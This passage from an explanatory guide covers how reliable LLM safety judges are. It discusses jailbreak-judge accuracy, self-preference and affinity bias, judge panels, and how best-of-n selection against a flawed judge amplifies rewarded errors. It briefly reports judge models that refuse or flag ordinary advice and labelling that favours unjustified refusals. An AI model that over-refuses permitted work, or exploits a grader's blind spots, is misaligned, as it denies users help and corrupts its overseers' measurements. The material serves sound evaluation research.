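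Errors in specificity matter even more when unsafe replies are rare. With a sensitivity of 0.80, lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the corrected rate from 9.3% to 2.9%, and a specificity below 0.88 makes it negative. In the study of AI recommenders, one catalogue had only three labelled examples of missing titles, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

### Judges on unfamiliar outputs

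*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint by researchers in Munich and Montreal, tested how well judges perform when the outputs change. It concludes that judges used to measure how well models resist jailbreaks are about as reliable as a coin flip.

The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, from asking plainly to automatically searching for wording that would get the model to comply. People then scored 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not labels.

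The preprint distinguishes three kinds of shift. An attack shift occurs when a jailbreak produces strange or garbled text unlike the harmful answers the judge learned from. A model shift occurs when the judge grades a model whose style is new to it. A data shift is a change of subject, for example from explicit violence to subtle propaganda.

The researchers tested four published safety judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Many results were close to that. When the researchers simply asked the models for something harmful, HarmBench's judge correctly judged about 45% of answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of answers from a larger Gemma model. For each attack on the Llama model, they also measured how often another judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one. This ranged from 48% to 64%, so no choice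 of threshold would have made it reliable. Even on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy was only 70%.

These alarming figures describe a hard subset of answers. To save labour, the team had people label only the answers that a fifth judge had already flagged. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless answer in the data, and most of the plain refusals that any judge would pass were missing. People found that only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful. Even a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would do equally badly if about 1.7% of all answers were harmful, because there would be so many more harmless ones to get wrong. The data also can't show how many harmful answers the fifth judge missed.

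False alarms can still inflate an attack's reported success rate. Some attacks make thousands of attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any one of them, so even a judge that is rarely wrong can count a failed attack as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

### Comparing two versions of a student

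To find out whether training made its student safer, the pharmacy could measure the judge's error rates only once and use them to correct the judge's results from before and after training. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this correction still works when the share of bad answers changes, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of judge error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

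The problem comes from the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Because the correction divides by $J$, any mistake in the error rates has a larger effect on the corrected result when $J$ is smaller. Here $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, each with a confidence interval. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind. The pharmacy should label a fresh sample from the trained student instead of relying on the old error rates.

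### Regulated advice

Medicine is a difficult subject for an AI judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) had six models judge answers by GPT-4o mini. One set of 300 answers covered advice in regulated fields such as finance, and automated decisions such as hiring. Another 56 answers covered violence, crime and similar harms.

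They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but for any number of labellers.

| Question to the judges (English answers) | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |

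The six judges agreed on whether advice was safe slightly less often than chance would predict. Raw agreement was still 74%, because most judges called nearly everything safe. Two judges that each pass 95% of replies at random will agree about 90% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, marking most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

Some of this disagreement is about policy, and a written rule would have settled it. Haiku's position is reasonable. Other failures are harder to excuse. In a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, the researchers found that it was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. It rated one answer safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation, where it flagged the missing warnings. The study had no human labels, so it measures consistency and can't show which judge was right.

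A reply can break the pharmacy's rule by leaving out the referral to a pharmacist. The check set therefore needs plenty of replies that are accurate and polite but never mention a pharmacist, and the pharmacy should calculate sensitivity for those separately. A judge could have an overall sensitivity of 0.80 by catching every stated dose but only half of the missing referrals.

### Tests with altered replies

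A developer can look for some faults in a judge before paying for many labels. The RAND tool rewrites an answer in ways that should change the verdict, such as making a good answer break the rule, or in ways that shouldn't, such as paraphrasing it, changing its length, or adding blank lines and spaces. It can also submit the same answer repeatedly to see whether the verdict varies.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges this way. None was reliable throughout, and the cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, did at least as well as the more expensive ones. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict for 72% of paraphrases on average, but for only 50% to 62% of answers with altered spacing. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of national-security misuse, spacing mattered less, and the judges did worse on answers rewritten to reverse the correct verdict, getting only half of them right.

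I would not rank judges on these numbers, since most tests used ten answers. A judge that gets eight out of ten right could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The altered answers also need checking. One model wrote them and another usually verified them, and human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations.

The method is still useful and takes little effort. The pharmacy could take 50 good replies to the kidney question, delete the referral from each, and count how many the judge then flags. This measures the judge's sensitivity to that one fault. It can't reveal faults nobody thought to plant, so it doesn't replace testing the judge on the student's real replies.

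### Judges that pass nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a panel of judges can make up for a weak one. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling five of those sets took about 200 hours.

Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be 91% accurate, compared with 92.5% for a judge that approved everything.

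Majority voting didn't fix this. The panel caught only 19% of invalid feedback, because most of its members approved nearly everything. Jain and colleagues therefore used a minority veto, rejecting feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges called it invalid. They compared how closely each method estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid. After malformed verdicts were repaired, the largest error was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto.

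But the veto still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were good largely because its mistakes offset each other. With 7.5% of feedback invalid, it would wrongly pass about 5.2% of all items and wrongly reject about 4.2%. Those errors nearly cancel in an average, but a pharmacy that used such a panel to filter training data would still let through more than two-thirds of the bad replies. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all fourteen judges, so no voting rule could have caught it. Judges with similar training are especially likely to miss the same errors.

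The team's other method uses the human labels more fully. It applies the equation for the flagged rate to every pairing of writer and judge, then searches for the quality of each writer and the error rates of each judge that best fit all 196 results. Without human labels to constrain the search, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one model's feedback labelled, the method matched the best panel, and with five, its largest error was 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which was not true in Fiedler's biology test. The veto needs labels too, because the team used them to choose the threshold of four. These results are for feedback on code, so the pharmacy would have to find its own threshold on its own replies.

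### Combining both kinds of label

For a single student, there is a simpler way to stretch a few human labels. The estimator PPI++ (the initials stand for prediction-powered inference) starts from the unsafe rate that people found in the check set and adjusts it using the judge:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human rate}+\lambda\,(\text{flagged rate in all replies}-\text{flagged rate in the check set})$$

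If pharmacists find 9% of a random check set unsafe, and the judge flags 11.5% of that set but 12% of all replies, the check set was probably a little safer than the rest. Multiplying that half-point difference by a $\lambda$ of 0.6 and adding it to the pharmacists' figure raises the estimate to 9.3%. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the same subtraction that Xia and colleagues use to correct a training loss. PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to the value that makes the estimate least noisy. If the judge's flags are unrelated to the human labels, that value is close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

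The table compares three ways of using 500 random human labels and 20,000 verdicts. It assumes a true rate of 9.3%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points |
| Correction for known errors | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

The correction does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the unsafe rate. PPI++ keeps that evidence, and with 500 labels it does about as well as 890 labels would without the judge. The judge has already graded every reply, so this gain takes almost no extra work.

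The correction is useful when the pharmacy has a new batch of replies but no new labels, though it then has to rely on the old error rates. If it can collect new labels, PPI++ with a fresh sample is safer but can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points when the real lead was 4.8.

Both methods correct an average over many replies. Neither identifies which replies the judge got wrong, so they can't clean a training set.

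### Recording how each label was made

To correct individual labels, it helps to know how the judge reached them. Asking it again produces another verdict, but doesn't show whether it misread the question or misapplied the rule. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) separates reading from applying the rules. A language model only fills in a form about each prompt and answer, with entries such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the entries into a verdict, from "helpful compliance" (best) to "harmful compliance" (worst), and the answer with the better verdict is labeled as preferred.

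Everything is stored, so anyone can recompute the label without the model. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 465 preference pairs in their training set. In an earlier version, the model filled in the whole form while looking at the prompt and one answer together. The record showed that in 291 of 481 pairs, it had described the same prompt differently depending on which answer came with it. Describing each prompt once, on its own, reversed 65 of the 465 labels.

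A reproducible label may still be wrong. The researchers compared the model's entries for 200 prompts with the most common answer from six people. The model recognised fictional settings perfectly, but was right only 76% of the time about whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43 errors, the model marked a request for steps where people didn't. Under the rules, that entry can make an unjustified refusal on a sensitive topic count as justified, so the errors favour refusing.

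The model also failed to fill in the form for eight prompts, replying instead with a refusal or an offer of support. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the test set marked as harmful and about self-harm. Dropping failed items, a common shortcut, would have removed more than a third of this most sensitive group, even though the overall success rate was 96%. Nobody compared the form's entries about the answers with human labels, so the accuracy of the finished preferences is unknown.

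The pharmacy could store the judge's reply to each checklist question and use a short program to compute the verdict from those replies. When a pharmacist disputes a label, the pharmacy could check the record to see whether the judge overlooked the user's kidney disease or the rule was wrong. If the rule changes, the program can relabel everything without calling the judge again, as long as the new rule needs no new questions.

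### When the human label is wrong

So far, the human labels have counted as correct, but people make mistakes too, and when unsafe replies are rare, a few mistakes can distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the 93 unsafe replies in a set of 1,000. If the pharmacists wrongly mark just 2% of the safe replies as unsafe, they add about 18 replies to the unsafe group. The judge rightly passes nearly all of these, but each pass counts as a miss, so its measured sensitivity drops to about 68%.

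Expert labels can be wrong too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in all these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

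There is no definitive test for whether a reply about paracetamol contains enough warning, so reviewers may be tempted to defend the human label or to accept the judge's verdict because it is fluently argued. The pharmacy should send disputed replies to a pharmacist who didn't label them, with the arguments for both verdicts and no indication of which came from the judge.

It should also send the pharmacist some replies on which the judge and the panel agreed. If the pharmacist reviews only disagreements, every correction to a human label will raise the judge's score, and mistakes that the judge and the panel both made will stay in the check set.

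## Choosing a judge that does not favour the model it grades

The pharmacy's check set shows how often a judge is wrong about the student's replies, but not whether the judge would be equally lenient with the same mistakes from another model. If the judge would be stricter with the other model, the student's grades are inflated because of its relation to the judge, and an unrelated judge might be fairer.

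Self-preference is a bias only when a judge rates its own answers above equally good ones. Measuring it therefore requires a separate way to find out how good the answers are, as well as a count of how often the judge picks its own. For example, if a strong model prefers its own answer in 80% of comparisons with a weaker model, and its answers really are better 80% of the time, the judge may have made no mistakes.

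### Recognising one's own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models or by people. It was asked in some prompts to choose the better summary and in others to choose the one it had written. The researchers averaged the results over both orders, because swapping the summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89%.

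All three models favoured their own summaries, and some of the evidence for this doesn't rely on human ratings. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rated the summaries the same way, and GPT-4 gave its own a 70% chance of being better, GPT-3.5 would give its own a 30% chance. But for every pair of models, the chances they gave their own summaries added up to more than 100%.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. When the summaries carried false authorship labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever one was labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

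The correlation suggests that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove this. Models that they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, followed the same linear trend.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, offers a simpler explanation. To grade an answer, a model in effect answers the question again and compares the two answers. Two runs of the same model usually agree more than two different models do, so a judge tends to approve its own earlier answer even without recognising it.

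### Equally poor answers from other models

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it and it is guessing. In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and asked again. Write $s(a,b)$ for the probability that the judge chooses $a$ over $b$. The self-preference on one question is then

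$$s(\text{own poor answer},\ \text{reference})-s(\text{another model's poor answer},\ \text{reference})$$

The table gives averages for five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval. The middle column follows from the other two figures.

| Judge | Chooses its own poor answer | Chooses another model's poor answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
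| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model is guessing, though without the control it looks like the most biased judge. The largest model makes far fewer mistakes, but it accepts poor answers about twice as often when they are its own as when they come from other models.

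Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment, using GPT-5 to judge which summaries were better, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own poor summary than another model's, although this is based on only 163 summaries.

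Self-preference is not negligible in a strong judge, despite the 10.4% figure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the difference was 19 points for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The control is also imperfect, because "equally poor" means only that both answers lost to the same reference, and on open-ended tasks other AI models decided which answer lost. However, matching the answers more strictly gave similar results.

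The control affects how a developer should fix a lenient judge. If the judge passes bad answers mainly because it can't tell that they are bad, an equally weak judge from another company will pass many of them too. The pharmacy would then need a better judge, or one that can compare each answer with a pharmacist's reference answer. Asking the judge to reason first isn't a reliable fix, because it reduced self-preference in some of the experiments and increased it in others, especially for Qwen models.

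### Pairs of equal quality

A more direct way to test strong judges is to give them two answers of about the same quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 20 models to 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the two scores and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and their average scores were 0.125 points apart.

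Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. Every pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if the model made it both times. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of answers by other models, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target. The measure of self-preference is

$$\beta=\text{rate of choosing its own answer}-\text{rate of choosing the target}$$

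| Judge | Chooses its own | Chooses the target | $\beta$ | Right on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 points | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The "clear pairs" are answers at least 2.5 points apart, where a competent judge should spot the better one. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate of the 20 judges on these pairs and also had the strongest self-preference. Of the 13 models that got at least 80% of the clear pairs right, six noticeably favoured themselves and four noticeably favoured others. A capable judge can still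 be biased, so the pharmacy can't choose its judge from a general leaderboard. It should also repeat the test whenever the judge changes version, because the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had a $\beta$ of +22.6 points.

Yang and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that subtracting the baseline removes the effect of general tastes in style. Either answer in a baseline pair could be the target, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge sticks to its choice when the order changes. Subtracting it corrects for position bias, but a judge that both likes and writes long answers will still choose its own more often than the baseline predicts. For a pharmacy this may not matter much, since a student that shares the judge's style will get the undeserved points either way.

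The larger weakness is that two AI judges decide what counts as equal. They differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the answers, more than the gap allowed within an "equal" pair. If both judges underrate a model's answers, that model will look biased when it correctly prefers its own. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, including many close calls. That is decent agreement, and the AI scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels. The pharmacy could still have its pharmacists choose the pairs of equally good replies, since its rule is narrow and it needs only 100 or so.

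To reduce self-preference, the researchers had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but the cut was 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged about 19% in the other three. Judging one criterion at a time is easy to try, and it may also make the judge stricter, since Liao and colleagues found that judges were more lenient with a rule when it was part of a long list.

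### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

If the prompt identifies the author, a judge can be biased without recognising its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested the effect of authorship labels on material without any writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 sentences. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and similar qualities.

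When the judges weren't told which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher, but nearly every other judge gave Kimi's selections high scores too. The researchers therefore adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. This left a self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to zero without two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

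They then added labels to the prompt that described a selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, whether or not this was true. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and who had actually made them had no significant effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

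In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. A pipeline can avoid this effect by giving the judge the text without a model name or any phrase such as "your previous answer".

Hiding who wrote a reply is easy when the judge receives each reply in a new prompt. It is harder in a design like the critique step of Constitutional AI, where a model reviews its own reply and the conversation can show who wrote it. Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels, so the size of the effect in such conversations is unknown.

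### Measuring shared mistakes with CAPA

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't help if the judge has learned the same errors as the student. In October, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarised Google's guidance on auditing AI judges, which warns that judges may give higher scores to answers from models related to them. But "related" is vague, and two models from different companies may also have learned the same errors.

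*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which measures how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree most of the time just because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

Suppose the student and a possible judge each answer 80 of 100 questions about medicines correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When both are wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. We would therefore expect them to give the same answer on 64% + 1.3% = 65.3% of the questions.

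In general, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has $m$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\,\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

For the observed agreement on one question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. This is the chance that they would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its probabilities. The average over all questions is $c_{\text{obs}}$, and

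$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA uses probabilities to avoid treating a near tie as a firm choice. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ, but CAPA counts the agreement as 0.50, not 0.

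The table compares two invented judges for the pharmacy's student. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model puts all its probability on one option.

| Out of 100 questions | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 65 |
| Only the student right | 8 | 15 |
| Only the judge right | 8 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same option | 9 | 2 |
| Both wrong, different options | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 0.81 | 0.67 |
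| CAPA | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Now suppose each judge grades the student's answers by comparing them with its own. The related judge approves 9 of the student's 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 correct ones. The unrelated judge approves only 2 wrong answers but rejects 15 correct ones. Both make 17 mistakes, so their overall accuracy is the same. But the related judge misses more of the student's errors, which is the more dangerous fault when the answers are about kidney disease.

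### Higher scores for similar models

To test whether real judges behave this way, Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult questions that can be answered with or without multiple-choice options. They asked 39 models each question in both forms. They calculated the CAPA values from the multiple-choice answers, and nine judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a solution.

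All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, a tendency the researchers call affinity bias. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The similarity between a model and its judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the marks the judge gave. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was significant for all of them. The link was weakest for the four largest judges, the Llama and Qwen models with 32 billion parameters or more.

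The control isn't perfect, since it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version while the judges marked free text. The researchers also note that they can't prove similarity causes the higher marks, because they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. But shared false beliefs are a plausible cause, and they would raise a student's marks even if the judge did not favour related models.

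Choosing a judge from another developer may also become less effective as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the adjustment for chance. The reason isn't clear, though the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow users' requests). These were open models from early 2025 or before, so the pharmacy would have to measure the overlap again for the judges it can buy today.

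Similarity between models also matters when one model labels training data for another. In another experiment, the researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 combinations of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models were less alike before training. A smaller model that differs from the larger one can correct mistakes the larger one would otherwise keep, as long as it is accurate enough to get some of those cases right.

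### A judge related to the teacher

The judge can also be related to the student through the training data, as when a commercial model grades a small open model trained on its replies. Li, Sun and colleagues called this problem preference leakage in a 2025 paper, which Yang and colleagues cite in their account of biases towards particular model families.

To rule out leakage, the pharmacy needs to know who wrote the training replies, including any the open model's developer used before release. If it can't find out, it can test for leakage with two teacher models.

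It trains one copy of its student on replies from teacher A and another on replies from teacher B. Both teachers then judge the two students' answers to the same prompts. Say judge A prefers student A in 62% of comparisons, while judge B prefers student A in 46%. The 16-point gap suggests that at least one judge favours its own student, but it doesn't show which. If pharmacists prefer student A half the time, judge A overrates its own student by 12 points and judge B overrates its own by 4. Averaging the two judges' figures would not give a neutral result, because the average of 54% still favours student A.

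The judge's own training can also affect its standards. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (November 2026) had models trained to have different characters grade the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a model family didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. A judge that doesn't favour the student can therefore still be unsuitable for the pharmacy. One trained to be very cautious might penalise every model's replies for giving the printed maximum for paracetamol. An experiment on stories can't establish how large that effect would be for medical advice, so the pharmacy should compare the candidate judges on its own check set.

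### Three judges instead of one

A panel of judges from different model families may cancel out each judge's biases. How well this works depends on how much their mistakes differ.

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of replies, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong only when at least two of them happen to err on the same reply. The chance of this is

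$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=2.8\%$$

Now suppose that half of each judge's errors are ones that all three share. Let $s$ be the chance of a shared error, here 5%. On the remaining 95% of replies, each judge errs separately with probability $q$. For the total to be 10%, $0.05+0.95q$ must equal 0.10, so $q$ is about 5.3%. The panel's error rate is

$$s+(1-s)(3q^2-2q^3)\approx5.8\%$$

| Share of each judge's errors that all three make | Panel's error rate |
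|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't bring the middle figure below 5%, because they would all make the shared errors. One judge with a 5% error rate would be better than any such panel and would need a third as many calls as a panel of three.

The pharmacy can estimate the overlap in its judges' errors from its human check set. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of 500 randomly chosen replies, both will be wrong on about 5 replies if their errors are independent, and on about 26 if half of their errors are shared. This comparison uses the pharmacy's own replies and needs neither multiple-choice questions nor access to the judges' probabilities. Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, because two correct judges will both seem wrong when the label is wrong. A pharmacist should review those replies before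 the pharmacy rejects the panel.

Real panels can perform much worse than the calculation for independent judges predicts. When Jain and colleagues tested fourteen judges, even a minority veto missed most of the invalid feedback, because so much of it got past every judge. The trend towards similar mistakes means that a panel of the strongest models from three companies may be less independent than it looks.

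The panel should therefore use different kinds of evidence as well as different models. One judge could compare the reply with a pharmacist's reference answer, while a program checks whether the reply gives a number of tablets. If all three judges rely on their training data for facts about ibuprofen, they may all make the same mistake.

### Giving better-behaved models more weight

A majority vote counts every judge equally. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) instead gives some judges more influence, without using any human labels. It assumes that a model whose own behaviour better fits a set of principles is also better at judging whether others follow them.

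Every model in a group answers the same prompts, and every model also acts as a judge. The judge sees the principles and two answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each answer separately before choosing one or declaring a tie. The researchers present each pair in both orders and count contradictory choices as a tie. From these choices, they estimate how strongly each judge $i$ favours the answers of each model $j$. They call this trust and write it $T_{ij}$, with each judge's trust adding up to 1. A model's score is then

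$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

The scores appear on both sides because each judge's trust is weighted by that judge's own score. The calculation starts with equal weights, works out the scores, uses them as the new weights, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

Without outside labels, this can reward a group of related models for favouring one another. Suppose two related models each give 47.5% of their trust to themselves, 47.5% to each other and 5% to an outsider. The outsider gives itself 80% and each of the others 10%. A plain average of the three judges gives the outsider a score of 0.30. The weighted score is 0.20, because the related models raise each other's influence. It would be the same whether those two are better aligned or just biased in the same direction.

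Chang and colleagues did find some evidence for their method. On a set of principles about kindness, the models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. In a separate test with 448 graduate-level science questions, 15 models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking matched the true ranking on 93 of the 105 pairs of models.

The science test supports the assumption for knowledge, since a model that can answer a question is well placed to grade it. It is weaker evidence about values. The researchers suspect that kind models judge kindness better, but doubt that plainspoken models are better judges of plain speaking. Their check for family effects was inconclusive. When they added Claude 3.5 Haiku to the group, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose, but adding Sonnet slightly lowered Haiku's score.

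The pharmacy can test whether the models that follow its own rule most reliably are also the best at spotting violations. Each candidate judge would answer the pharmacy's prompts, and pharmacists would count how often it gives personal dosing advice without a referral. They would then compare this with how well the same model detects missing referrals in the check set. If the most reliable models also detect violations best, the pharmacy has a reason to give them more weight. If not, it should weight the judges by their results on the check set.

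## Training against the judge and watching for rewarded errors

Whichever judge the pharmacy chooses will still misgrade some replies, and training on its scores teaches the model to produce more of the replies that the judge overrates.

### How a 2% error spreads

Suppose 2% of the student's replies to dosing questions recommend a number of tablets and then add "ask your pharmacist", and the judge gives these replies its top score. If the pharmacy samples $n$ replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, it gets a bad reply whenever the sample contains one. The chance of that is $1-0.98^n$, which is 28% for the best of 16 and 73% for the best of 64. Meta's ALMA used its judge to choose the best of 200 answers, and with a sample that large the chance would be 98%.

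Such a judge can still look useful at first. Suppose 20% of replies are good, and both the judge and the pharmacists score them 0.8. Another 78% are mediocre, and both score them 0.5. They disagree only about the remaining 2%, the bad replies, which the judge scores 1 and the pharmacists score 0.

| Replies sampled | Bad replies chosen | Judge's average score | Pharmacists' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
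| 1 | 2% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.95 | 0.22 |

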